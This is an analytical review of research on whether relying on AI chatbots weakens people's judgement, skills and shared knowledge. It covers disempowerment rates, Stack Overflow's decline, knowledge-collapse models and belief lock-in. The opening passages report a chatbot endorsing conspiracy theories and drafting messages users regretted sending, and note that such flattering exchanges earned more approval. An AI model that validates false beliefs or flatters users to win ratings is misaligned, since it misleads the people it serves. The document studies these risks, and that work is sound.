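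Signs that a distortion had actually happened were rarer still. In 0.048% of conversations, users had adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed, and some of them ended relationships or filed documents because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted against their values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. Sharma and colleagues found no such signs for value judgements. They regard these figures as minimums, because people who regret a decision seldom return to tell the chatbot.

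In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users had adopted a false belief, presumably because they did not know it was false. Users gave far fewer thumbs-up when they had acted against their values. Conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common in the rated set between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause, and the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed.

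Ratings like these could teach a model to flatter people if developers trained on them directly. Sharma and colleagues tested a less direct route, using a scoring model that Anthropic had trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers. For each of 360 artificial prompts, they used it to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers. This did not make disempowering answers much more or less common.

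The low rates are some reassurance that few conversations involve delusions or people handing over the running of their lives. They are not evidence against premise 2, because Sharma and colleagues were not looking for ordinary unchecked reliance. A user who accepts an accurate summary of a drug trial without opening the trial has handed over the judgement, but she would not count as disempowered because her beliefs are accurate. Their evidence also comes from single conversations with one company's models, so it cannot show whether anyone is losing a skill.

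### Persuasion

A model can also change the mind of someone who never asked for its verdict. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) report that AI systems persuaded adults more effectively than champion debaters did, and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. People who change their minds have not necessarily stopped using their judgement, since they may have heard a better argument. Yielding to a model's bad arguments as readily as to its good ones would be a sign of lost judgement, but a comparison of total persuasive effect cannot show whether people did so.

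### Writing, calculators and search engines

Sceptics point out that people have feared this before. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who warned that writing would make people forgetful. Teachers later worried that calculators would ruin arithmetic, and others that search engines would ruin memory. People did lose some of these abilities, but mostly they moved their effort to other tasks. Pupils with calculators could spend more time working out which calculation a problem required. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that sailors who use GPS and forget how to navigate by the stars are not disempowered, because a lost skill matters only if people need it to see the world accurately, judge by their own values, or act on them.

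Heidari and Mohseni give the usual reply, that earlier tools left the judging to people. A nurse with a calculator still chooses the calculation and notices if the answer is forty times a normal dose. But she can ask a model to choose the calculation, carry it out, and check whether the dose is reasonable. If she accepts all three answers, she judges only whether to trust the model.

Some of the evidence supports this reply. The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments made people more confident even when it was often wrong, so they were less likely to feel a need to check. The programmers who asked the assistant to check their code learned the least, although there were only four of them. Other evidence counts against the reply. The programmers who asked only conceptual questions, the students who practised with hints, and the people for whom Contractor and Reyes found gains all had models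 that could have done the judging, but they learned roughly as much as people without AI, or more.

None of these findings shows that models are worse than older tools, because the experiments did not compare the two conclusively. Shaw and Nave had no group that found the same wrong answers in a textbook or heard them from a confident friend, and Shen and Tamkin leave a comparison with human help to future work. The history of older tools is also less comforting than the sceptics suggest. *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot* notes that when aviation introduced autopilots, pilots had problems staying vigilant, keeping their skills and taking back control. The Polish endoscopists' detection rate fell after they had used software that only highlighted parts of an image. A tool can weaken a skill without writing fluent explanations if it does the part of the work that kept people in practice.

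### What happens over years

Shen and Tamkin's experiment took about an hour, and the endoscopy study covered a few months. Over years, the effects could be better or worse. People who regularly find out whether the model was right might learn when to trust it, as some of Shaw and Nave's participants did when they got feedback. A programmer gets such feedback when her program crashes, but a panel member may never learn that a summary left out an important trial. A student who never learns to pool trials also differs from a statistician who stops practising after twenty years, and a short experiment on either is not enough to predict what a profession will look like once the students have replaced the statisticians.

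Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, offers a theory of how such a loss could stay hidden. In Meng's model, a person's unaided ability *k* changes from one period to the next as follows:

*k*(next) = (1 − δ)*k* + ℓ(1 − *a*) + ν*x*

Here δ is the rate at which ability fades without use, and *a* is the share of the demanding steps that the person leaves to AI. The function ℓ gives what she learns from doing the remaining steps herself, *x* is deliberate practice, and ν is how much she gains from it. If she leaves all the demanding steps to AI and never practises, the last two terms are zero and her ability only fades. At 5% a year, she would have about 60% of it left after ten years.

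Her work would not reveal this, because in Meng's model her output in normal times is her ability multiplied by a factor that rises with her use of AI and with the AI's quality. If her ability falls from 1 to 0.8 while the factor rises from 1.5 to 2, her output rises from 1.5 to 1.6. She also estimates the risk of an AI failure from how often she has seen one, so each year without a failure lowers her estimate and makes her more willing to rely on the AI. Her loss of ability becomes visible only when the AI fails or cannot do the task.

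This account makes clear what to look for, but Meng derives the decline from assumptions and did not measure it. The multiplication also implies that the most able people gain the most from AI. But in the workplace studies Shen and Tamkin review, which cover call centres, consulting, legal work and writing, less skilled workers usually gained the most.

Testing the theory would mean following people for years while some of them worked without AI, and it has proved hard to keep participants from using AI for even an hour. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, which had stricter warnings, 25% still did.

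## Whether shared knowledge keeps growing

A doctor who stops working through hard cases may lose some of her skill, and other doctors lose whatever she would have discovered and shared. The first half of premise 3 concerns this second loss. The claim is that a community comes to depend on models to expand its shared knowledge, because people who rely on models add less to it.

The main formal version of this argument is *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a working paper that Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar published in February 2026. In their model, a community can lose all its general knowledge even if everyone in it gets excellent advice and uses it sensibly. The paper is purely theoretical, so it can show how such a collapse could happen but not whether one is under way.

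### One effort, two benefits

Suppose a doctor must choose a dose of a blood thinner for an 80-year-old man with bad kidneys. She reads about how the drug leaves the body, studies his blood tests and works out a dose. She does this to treat him, and she mostly gains context-specific knowledge about his case. Along the way she may notice that patients with bad kidneys bleed more on this drug than the trials suggested. If she reports this, the guideline panel and every other doctor can use it, but reporting it barely helps her own patient.

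Now suppose an AI agent reads the man's records and recommends a dose that is nearly always right. The doctor has much less reason to work out the dose herself, and she may be right to take the advice. But she would have noticed the bleeding only by doing that work, and the agent's recommendation does not replace that observation. If thousands of doctors do the same, the panel hears about far fewer problems.

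The next generation of doctors inherits poorer general knowledge, which also makes it less worthwhile for them to study their own patients. A doctor gains little from knowing exactly how bad a patient's kidneys are without knowing what the drug does in people with bad kidneys. Doctors therefore put more effort into studying their patients when general knowledge is better, and less when they can get good advice about the case.

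### How the stock grows and shrinks

Acemoglu and colleagues treat general knowledge as the ability to predict something that keeps changing, such as which treatments work as new drugs and diseases appear. They measure the stock of it, *X*, by the precision of the community's predictions, which is one divided by the variance of the errors. From one period to the next, the stock changes as follows:

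1/*X*(*t*+1) = 1/(*X*(*t*) + λ*E*) + Σ²

Here *E* is the total effort people make, λ is how much public information each unit of effort yields, and Σ² is how much the world changes between periods. Effort first adds λ*E* to the stock, and then the world changes, which makes everyone's predictions less certain. In this model, knowledge goes out of date rather than being forgotten. If Σ² were zero, the stock could never shrink, so the model fits medicine and programming better than mathematics, where a theorem stays true.

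For an example, take Σ² = 0.5 and hold λ*E* at 1. A stock of 1 grows to 2 when people add the results of their effort, and the change in the world brings it back to 1, because 1/2 + 0.5 = 1. The stock therefore stays there. The chance that a prediction falls within one unit of the truth is

*G*(*X*) = 2Φ(√*X*) − 1

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. At *X* = 1 this chance is about 0.68.

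If people now make only a quarter of the effort, λ*E* falls to 0.25. The stock drops to 0.77 after one period and 0.68 after two, and settles near 0.59, where the chance of a good general prediction is about 0.56. If they make no effort, 1/*X* rises by 0.5 every period. The stock then halves in two periods, falls to a sixth of its starting level after ten, and tends to zero.

These numbers are only an illustration in which effort is fixed. In the full model, people choose how much effort to make, and they make less as the stock falls.

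### How much effort people make

Each person in the model tries to predict both the general state of the world and the facts of her own case. Her precision about her own case is

*Y* = *y*₀ + μ*e* + τ

where *y*₀ is what she knows without trying, *e* is her effort, μ is how much each unit of effort teaches her about the case, and τ is the accuracy of the AI's advice. Apart from a constant, her expected payoff is

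*U* = *A*·*G*(*X*) + *B*·*G*(*X*)·*G*(*Y*) − *e*^α/α

The first term is the value of getting the general prediction right, and the second is the extra value of getting the case right as well. Getting only the case right has no value. The last term is the burden of effort, and because α is greater than 1, each extra unit of effort adds more burden than the one before.

A doctor takes *X* as given when she decides how hard to work, since one person's contribution is too small to change it and only later doctors would benefit. She stops at the point where a little more effort would cost as much as it gains her. Setting the derivative of *U* with respect to *e* to zero gives

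*B*·*G*(*X*)·μ·*g*(*Y*) = *e*^(α−1)

The left side is the gain from slightly more effort and the right side is the added burden of making it. The function *g* is the slope of *G*, or how much a little more precision improves the chance of a good prediction. This slope falls quickly. Raising *Y* from 1 to 4 lifts the chance of getting the case right from 68% to 95%, but a little more precision then improves that chance by only about a ninth as much as it did at *Y* = 1. More accurate advice raises *Y*, which reduces the gain from effort, so people make less effort. A larger stock of general knowledge raises *G*(*X*), which multiplies the gain, so people make more effort.

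In the example, the fall in the stock from 1 to 0.59 cuts *G*(*X*) by about 18%, and the reward for effort falls with it. How far effort falls depends on its elasticity, the percentage by which effort changes when its reward changes by 1%, which in the model is ε = 1/(α − 1). If the elasticity is 1, effort falls by at most 18%. If it is 5, effort could fall by as much as 63%, which would take the stock down to about 0.39 and reduce effort again. The actual falls would be somewhat smaller, because a person who makes less effort knows less about her case and so gains more from further work.

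### When the stock collapses

The critical value of the elasticity ε is 4. When *X* is close to zero, *G*(*X*) is roughly proportional to √*X*, so the effort people choose is proportional to *X*^(ε/2). The effort needed to keep the stock from shrinking is proportional to *X*². If ε is above 4, chosen effort falls faster than the effort needed as *X* gets smaller, and a small stock shrinks to nothing. If ε is below 4, it falls more slowly and a small stock recovers.

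With an elasticity below 4, the stock of general knowledge can settle at only one positive level, and every community that starts with some general knowledge ends up there. More accurate advice lowers this level gradually, so the stock does not collapse suddenly. But the level approaches zero as accuracy increases without limit, so the loss can still be severe.

With an elasticity above 4, the outcome depends on how accurate the advice is. Below a critical accuracy, τ_c, the stock of general knowledge has three steady states: zero, a high level, and an unstable level in between. The stock moves to the high level if it starts above the unstable one and falls to zero if it starts below it. More accurate advice raises the unstable level and lowers the high one until they meet at τ_c and disappear. Above τ_c, the stock tends to zero wherever it starts, which Acemoglu and colleagues call complete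 collapse. A small improvement in the AI can therefore cause a community that would have kept a good deal of general knowledge to eventually lose all of it.

With an elasticity above 4, a 10% fall in the reward for effort would cut effort by more than a third, which is a very strong response. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that effort is less elastic where institutions require a minimum, as medicine does with its compulsory years of training. They do not claim that any real profession has an elasticity above the critical value.

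### The case for less precise advice

More accurate advice helps people make better decisions about their own cases, but in the long run it leaves them with less general knowledge to apply. The benefit shrinks as advice improves, because there are fewer mistakes left to prevent. The harm grows relative to the benefit, because each further loss of general knowledge matters more when little is left. Long-run welfare therefore rises with accuracy up to a best level, τ*, which may be zero, and falls beyond it. The proof requires that people know a minimum about their own case without effort or advice (*y*₀ of at least √2 − 1, or about 0.41).

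After a complete collapse, the payoff is no better than if nobody had any information, even if the advice about each case is perfect. This follows from the assumption that knowing only the case is worth nothing. A patient can follow an agent's instruction to take one tablet twice a day without knowing any pharmacology, but the instruction is only good if somebody knows what the drug does. *X* measures the community's knowledge, not the patient's, so the assumption is reasonable as long as knowledge of what the drug does has to come from people.

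Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that a regulator could improve welfare by adding random noise to AI advice, so that people still have a reason to learn. If the stock of general knowledge is too low, the regulator first blocks the advice until people have rebuilt the stock, and then allows advice up to the accuracy τ*. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the research centre that issued the paper, describes this two-phase policy as necessary in general, but in the paper a community that still has plenty of general knowledge can skip the first phase. The proof also assumes that the stock would recover without AI, so it does not apply to a community whose stock has already fallen too far to recover.

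The policy does harm that hardly counts in the model. A doctor who gets deliberately imprecise advice will sometimes choose a worse dose, and patients will bleed as a result. Acemoglu and colleagues rank policies by average welfare over an endless future, and a moratorium of any finite length does not lower that average, however many people it harms.

The regulator would also have to set the cap precisely. In very large communities, the ratio of the best accuracy (τ*) to the accuracy at which the community loses everything (τ_c) approaches 1/α. Sudden collapse is possible only if α is below 1.25, which puts τ* above 80% of τ_c. A cap set 25% above τ* would therefore cause the collapse it was supposed to prevent. Calculating τ* requires knowing the elasticity of effort.

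There is also a political objection. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that no developer has an incentive to make its own product worse, and that countries ahead in AI have little interest in an international cap. They think limits within a single profession are more realistic, since several professions already regulate how their members give advice.

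They prefer the model's other remedy, pooling human knowledge better through forums, open repositories and professional bodies. In the basic model, this always raises welfare because the same effort reaches more people. But its protection grows slowly. In large communities, τ_c rises only with the logarithm of the number of people who share knowledge, so each tenfold increase in that number adds about the same amount to it.

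### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

The best field evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug benefits from fixing it, but writing up the solution on the site mostly benefits other people. This is close to the model's division between private and public benefits.

In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) estimate ChatGPT's effect on the site by comparing it with four similar sites that they expected ChatGPT to affect less. Two were for mathematics, at which ChatGPT was still poor. The other two were for Russian and Chinese programmers, who could not officially use it. The comparison covers the 48 weeks before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the 25 weeks after it. They assume that without ChatGPT,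 activity on the five sites would have kept moving roughly in parallel.

Six months after the release, posts on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the other sites. The average fall over the six months was 15%. Both figures include questions and answers. For questions alone, the average fall was 10%, and the evidence for it was statistically weak.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimate that posts by first-time users fell by about 8%, compared with 15% to 22% for people who had posted before. The loss to shared knowledge might have been small if ChatGPT had only taken over beginners' questions. The votes that posts received, a rough measure of their quality, barely changed. Posts also fell more for widely used programming languages, on which ChatGPT had more training data, which is consistent with people using it instead of the site.

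In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) also find that Stack Overflow declined, but they reach a different conclusion about who left. They used other popular websites to project how many visitors the site would have had without ChatGPT, and estimate that it lost about 12% of its daily traffic. The number of questions on the 50 most popular topics also fell compared with the same months a year earlier. In their data, newer users were the most likely to leave, and the remaining questions contained more long words, which they take as a sign of greater complexity. If they are right, the site lost its simpler questions first, which would make the early damage less serious.

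Stack Overflow has since lost nearly all its new questions. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* reports 3,862 questions in December 2025, 78% fewer than a year before. The site received 1,442 in July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), compared with 207,204 in its peak month, March 2014.

Generative AI cannot explain all of that fall, because the number of questions peaked long before it arrived, as Poleg notes in *Questions Humans Still Ask*. Weekly posts had already fallen from about 110,000 in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022. They then fell to 40,000 within six months of ChatGPT's release, a drop that would have taken two to three years at the earlier rate. AI's share is hard to separate in later years because capable models have also reached mathematicians and Russian and Chinese programmers, which is why Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did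 not extend their comparison beyond May 2023.

The evidence about Wikipedia is thinner. Acemoglu and colleagues say only that the pattern there "seems to be similar" to the one on Stack Overflow and do not give the size of the effect. They cite a 2025 study by Lyu and others, including Acemoglu and Ozdaglar, which found that people read and wrote fewer articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute for Wikipedia.

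These studies support one link in the model, that good AI advice leads to fewer public contributions. None of them tests the other two links, that fewer contributions leave the community with worse general knowledge and that this makes people try even less. Because Stack Overflow's old answers are still online, a researcher testing the model would have to find out whether programmers are getting worse at dealing with new tools that nobody has written about.

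### Where the effort went

Kallel and El Louadi find the mechanism plausible but think Acemoglu and colleagues leave out too much. One possibility is that programmers still reason about hard problems, but in private chats and company documents. The shared stock of knowledge might then have moved where researchers cannot count it.

In the model, people share general knowledge only within their own group, which the paper calls an island, and smaller islands accumulate less. A solution in a company's internal documents helps only that company's programmers, so moving knowledge into private places can shrink the shared stock even if nobody works less. Conversations with a chatbot are harder to classify, because the developer may train its next model on them and so pass the solution on to everyone. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe the move to chatbots as a shift of knowledge from the public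 to the private domain, since the developer has exclusive access to the conversations.

The questions do not seem to have moved to another public forum, at least at first. Burtch and colleagues found no detectable increase in activity in Reddit's communities for programmers. They found no decline there either, which they attribute to stronger social ties in those communities.

People may also use the time they save to work on harder problems. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a study by Neha Sharma and Li of about 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions from 2018 to 2023. Around the time ChatGPT appeared, the number of questions that combined topics in a new way rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month. This was evidence that programmers had redirected their effort, but the increase has not lasted on Stack Overflow. In July 2026, the site received fewer questions in total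 than that monthly increase. Programmers may be doing the same work elsewhere.

The paper has no full answer here, because people in its model have nothing else to learn about with the effort they save. In one extension, public contributions are proportional to *e*^β, so they can fall more slowly than effort does. A sudden collapse then requires an elasticity above 4/β (above 8 if β is one half). This makes collapse less likely, but people still cannot contribute more than before. Kallel and El Louadi are right that the mechanism would fail if people systematically contributed more. Studies that find workers finishing tasks faster do not settle the question, because they measure what the worker or the firm gains rather than what the public learns.

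### The unmeasured elasticity

The most important objection to the prediction of sudden collapse is that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to vary widely, since doctors, lawyers and engineers have licences, reputations and legal liability to protect, while people in less closely monitored work may have little reason to keep trying. They propose comparing teams or firms that adopt AI assistants at different times, and counting what each contributes to shared repositories and documentation. They concede that this would measure how visible contributions respond to AI, not quite the elasticity in the model. A study of the first few months could also miss slower changes in professional habits.

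Acemoglu and colleagues have no estimate in reply, but Kallel and El Louadi overstate the effect of a low elasticity. They write that it leaves no meaningful region of collapse, whereas in the original model it only makes the loss gradual. In a profession with an elasticity of 1, the stock of shared knowledge still falls whenever the AI's advice improves.

Kallel and El Louadi also propose a test based on a simplified version of the original model. In their version, AI advice gets worse as general knowledge declines, and they treat this as the theory's most distinctive prediction. In the original, the accuracy of advice doesn't depend on the stock of general knowledge. Advice that stayed accurate for decades would therefore count against their version but not necessarily against the original, in which general knowledge can collapse because AI gives good advice about individual cases.

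### If AI adds to the stock

Kallel and El Louadi say the model's most vulnerable assumption is that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. They cite AlphaFold's predicted protein structures, which any biologist can use. AI might also make human effort more productive, for instance by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report. Their criticism of the basic model is fair, but Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in two extensions.

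In one of them, AI helps pool what people have learned. The effective number of people who share knowledge grows with the AI's accuracy τ as *I*₀ + e^(ητ), where *I*₀ is the number without AI and η is how strongly pooling improves with accuracy. Help with writing reports would work the same way, because the equation for the stock multiplies the number of people by the public yield of their effort. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that general knowledge still vanishes as accuracy increases without limit if η is below ε/2. With an elasticity ε of 5, AI would eventually have to make pooling about twelve times as effective for each extra unit of accuracy to prevent this. With an elasticity of 1, an improvement of about 65% per unit would be enough. Better pooling is therefore a more realistic way to preserve general knowledge in professions where people keep working anyway.

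In the other extension, AI produces general knowledge without any human effort, which the paper calls synthetic data. This adds a constant, *S*, to the stock in every period:

1/*X*(*t*+1) = 1/(*X*(*t*) + λ*E* + *S*) + Σ²

The stock can then no longer fall to zero, and a larger *S* raises it. More accurate advice still lowers the stock if *S* stays the same. But a developer that builds a better model may well improve both its advice and its discoveries, and the paper does not show which effect would be stronger.

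Whether shared knowledge keeps growing probably depends on the field. Acemoglu and colleagues expect synthetic data to work best where a computer can check the result, as in games and formal proofs. Machine-made mathematics is the obvious candidate in 2026. A computer can't check a guideline panel's conclusions this way, because somebody still has to give the drug to patients and count the bleeds. Without such a check, training on AI output can make later models worse. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) examines this process, called model collapse, in a separate theory.

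Even a large *S* would not refute premise 3. In the earlier example with Σ² = 0.5, suppose that *S* is 1 and advice is so accurate that people make practically no effort. The stock settles at 1, where human effort had kept it, and the chance of a good general prediction is again 0.68. The community knows as much as before, but it now depends on the models for all its new knowledge. If the models stopped and people did not resume the work, the stock would halve within two periods.

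## Whether errors in the shared stock can still be corrected

A shared stock of knowledge can keep growing while parts of it are wrong. Suppose most doctors wrongly believe that a full dose of the newer blood thinner is safe for patients with bad kidneys. They write this in articles and forum posts, a developer trains a model on these texts, and the model gives the same advice to the next doctor who asks. The matching answer makes her more confident in the belief, and she passes it on. The second half of premise 3 is that a community in this position depends on models to correct its errors, and the models may repeat the errors instead.

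Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could end in lock-in, a state in which a belief is so entrenched across a population that contrary evidence no longer shifts it. This could happen without anyone intending it or knowingly spreading falsehoods.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In one formal model, an AI and its users try to estimate a fixed quantity, such as the share of kidney patients who bleed on a drug. In every period, they all measure it again, with random errors. Each user combines her own measurements with the AI's latest estimate, and the AI combines its own measurements with the estimates of all its users. Estimates held with more confidence count for more.

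Users mistakenly treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it partly reflects their own earlier beliefs. The AI is trained as if users' beliefs were independent of its earlier output, which is the same mistake in reverse. Every exchange therefore raises confidence, even if nobody has learned anything new.

Qiu and colleagues use a trust matrix to record who relies on whom. Each row below lists the weights one party gives to the others' stated confidence. A weight of 0 means ignoring it, and 1 means taking it at face value.

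| | AI | User 1 | User 2 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI** | 0 | λ₁ | λ₁ | … |
| **User 1** | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | … |
| **User 2** | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | … |

The AI gives each user the weight λ₁, each user gives the AI the weight λ₂, and users do not talk to each other. If *N* counts the AI and its users together, there are *N* − 1 users. Confidence then changes as follows:

*q*(AI, next) = *p* + (*N* − 1)λ₁*q*(user)

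*q*(user, next) = *p* + λ₂*q*(AI)

Here *q* is total confidence, and *p* is the confidence that comes from one's own measurements. Confidence that passes from the users to the AI and back returns multiplied by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is below 1, the returning confidence shrinks with each pass, and the measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the returning confidence grows exponentially, while *p* grows by the same small amount each period. New measurements soon have almost no effect on the estimate, which freezes before it reaches the truth.

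With 100 users (*N* = 101) and weights of 0.1 in both directions, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, exactly at the threshold. At weights of 0.11 it is 1.21, so confidence grows by about a fifth with each round trip. Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, since people and the AI can discount each other's confidence almost tenfold and still lock in a false belief.

### What the threshold depends on

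The condition looks weak because λ₁ does not change with the number of users. With a million users and λ₁ at 0.1, a λ₂ just above 0.00001 would be enough for lock-in. Keeping λ₁ fixed treats every user as a separate witness, so a million people repeating one rumour count as a million observations.

Suppose instead that the AI gives its users a fixed total weight, *c*, divided equally among them. Then λ₁ = *c*/(*N* − 1), so the number of users cancels out and lock-in requires *c*λ₂ to exceed 1. In the example *c* is 10, so users would have to give the AI a weight above 0.1, whether there were a hundred of them or a million. If *c* were only 1, they would have to give it a weight above 1, which means taking its confidence at more than face value. Qiu and colleagues concede in a footnote that people give less weight to each opinion as a group grows, and that a poll of five million may influence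 a reader less than a talk with five friends. They do not estimate either weight for a real chatbot, so the proof cannot establish whether real users are above the threshold.

The term "false" is also broad here, since it includes any estimate that never becomes exactly right. The users' errors are independent and mostly cancel out. With 100 users and weights of 0.11, the equations imply that the frozen estimate is typically off by about 3% of the error in a single measurement. Stronger trust leaves a larger error, because the estimate freezes earlier and rests on fewer measurements.

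Lock-in would do more harm if the errors were in the same direction, for instance because every doctor had learned from the same flawed trial. It would also do more harm if the truth changed after the estimate had stopped changing, as it might when patients started taking a new drug that interacts with the blood thinner. The formal model includes neither possibility, so it understates the danger in these cases and overstates it when many people make independent mistakes about something stable.

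In an extension, users have different weights that change over time. Lock-in still follows if the sum of the products λ₁λ₂ over all users stays above 1 and the weights change slowly enough. The proof would not cover a scandal that suddenly destroyed trust in a chatbot.

### A simulation with 100 users

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, which played both 100 users and an authority they consulted. The topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. One was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her ideals by staying on the US Supreme Court after a second cancer diagnosis. In each round, the authority read the users' opinions and stated its own, and then the users updated theirs.

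In another model, each opinion was a number from 0 to 1. Opinions about Ginsburg started in two groups with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9. On each of the four topics, opinions ended up near one end of the scale.

One published exchange illustrates the double counting. A simulated user thought Ginsburg's choice was selfish, and the authority repeated that opinion word for word. The user took this as confirmation and concluded more broadly that Ginsburg had failed her ideals.

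However, the extreme results may owe a lot to the instructions, which told the users that the authority had expertise, limited their opinions to fewer than ten words, and required an unambiguous stance. The same language model also played every part, so its leanings could have pulled the whole group in one direction. Nobody in the simulation received new evidence, so the results show that opinions can converge, but not that people would resist evidence against those opinions.

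### Changes in ChatGPT conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for real-world evidence in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They used a language model to extract the concepts in each conversation and arranged them in a tree, from general to specific. Their main measure, lineage diversity, is based on the size of the smallest branch that contains two concepts picked at random from users' messages. It is 1 if all the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts that had most to do with morality, politics or religion.

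On these concepts, diversity fell over time among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. Across all concepts it fell for both groups, but when the researchers removed messages that looked automated, it rose for GPT-3.5 users. In a further analysis, diversity tended to fall among heavy users as they used the chatbot more and to rise among light users, perhaps because newcomers kept finding new things to do with it.

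The more specific test used the dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. If new versions absorb users' beliefs and reinforce them, diversity should start falling faster on those dates. On the main measure, it did at all three switches. For the last GPT-3.5 version, though, three alternative measures showed declines that could easily be due to chance, and another showed a rise.

Qiu and colleagues then followed the 1% of people who used the site most, controlling for language, date and other differences. Each version update was associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, and both were small, at about a seventh of a standard deviation of the unexplained variation.

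A feedback loop is only one possible cause of the drops in diversity. A new version may answer differently, and so change what people ask next, even if it has learned nothing from its users. An update may also attract people with particular tasks, and the GPT-4 data has a four-month gap. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know why the drops occurred. Diversity also falls when people give up a mistaken belief, so less diversity does not necessarily mean more error. The data is a reason to run a randomized experiment, and Qiu and colleagues suggest one in which a browser extension alters the chatbot's answers.

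### Different models, similar answers

A second model is a useful check only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 language models on 100 requests with no single right answer and reported detailed results for 25 of them. Each model answered every request 50 times, at settings that encourage variety. The researchers converted each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, then scored how similar these were on a scale where 1 means identical.

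In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models mostly wrote that time is a river or, less often, a weaver. For a typical request, the 50 most similar answers came from about eight different models.

Random pairs of answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but they answered different requests, so they are a poor baseline. People asked for a metaphor about time would probably mention rivers too. Agreement is also desirable when a question has a right answer. Still, the study weakens the case for using a second chatbot to check the first, since models from rival companies sometimes produced identical phrases. Jiang and colleagues could not identify the cause, but they mention overlapping training data and training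 on other models' output as possibilities.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also offers a theory, which addresses whether a community should rely on one general model or several specialized ones. In this theory, everyone starts with one piece of evidence, then repeatedly averages their beliefs with those of their contacts and with an AI's summary of what everyone believes. Ideally, all the initial evidence would count equally, but a majority whose members talk mostly to each other has too much influence even without AI. If the majority is twice as large as the minority, and links within a group are five times as likely as links between groups, the majority's evidence gets 76% of the weight instead of the ideal 67%.

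An AI that retrains quickly on current beliefs absorbs this imbalance and feeds it back. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if retraining is faster than a certain speed, practically no way of weighting the training data improves learning across all the social divisions and habits of AI use they consider, though some weightings do when retraining is slower. Separate AIs that learn from people with first-hand knowledge of each topic improve learning on every topic, and replacing them with one general AI worsens learning on at least one.

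In the blood-thinner case, a system that learned only from kidney specialists might preserve their reports of bleeding, while a general model could obscure those reports by mixing them with everyone else's opinions. But this theory assumes that nobody receives evidence after the start, so it explains how a community might fail to use what it already knows without covering the effect of a new trial.

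### Narrower research

Scientists are less likely to correct an error if few of them study the topic it concerns. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues, analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 and identified 310,957 that used AI. The researchers placed the papers on a map of topics and measured how much of the map a batch of papers covered. Median coverage was 4.63% smaller for batches of AI papers than for batches of other papers, and the difference appeared in more than 70% of over 200 sub-fields.

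The 4.63% figure compares papers that used AI with papers that didn't. It does not mean that science as a whole has shrunk by that much, which would be surprising because only 0.75% of the papers used AI. Most of the period came before chatbots, and the AI in these papers was often a program that classified images or found patterns in measurements. The results for the years since 2023 point the same way, but Hao and colleagues call them preliminary.

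The most likely reason Hao and colleagues found for the concentration is that researchers use AI where there is plenty of data to analyse. Papers that cite a given AI paper cover 3.46% more ground than papers that cite a given non-AI paper, so AI papers do not seem to lead to narrow follow-up work. But papers that build on the same AI paper cite each other 22% less often. They call the result "lonely crowds", in which many people work on one popular problem without engaging with each other's work.

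The lack of engagement may matter more for error correction than the narrowing. Two teams that study the same protein can expose each other's mistakes, and Hao and colleagues accept that overlapping research can help replication, but this benefit depends on the teams reading each other's work. The study cannot establish that AI caused either pattern, because scientists chose whether to use it.

The protein-structure program AlphaFold seems to have had the opposite effect on the choice of topics. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that after its release, basic research on proteins without a known structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. AlphaFold supplied information where there had been little, so researchers had less reason to stay with well-studied proteins. Hill and Stein have so far found no similar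 shift in early drug development.

### Training on model output

Model collapse comes from a similar loop, which Shumailov and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024. If developers train each new model on the output of the one before, errors build up, and later models reflect the original human data less and less accurately.

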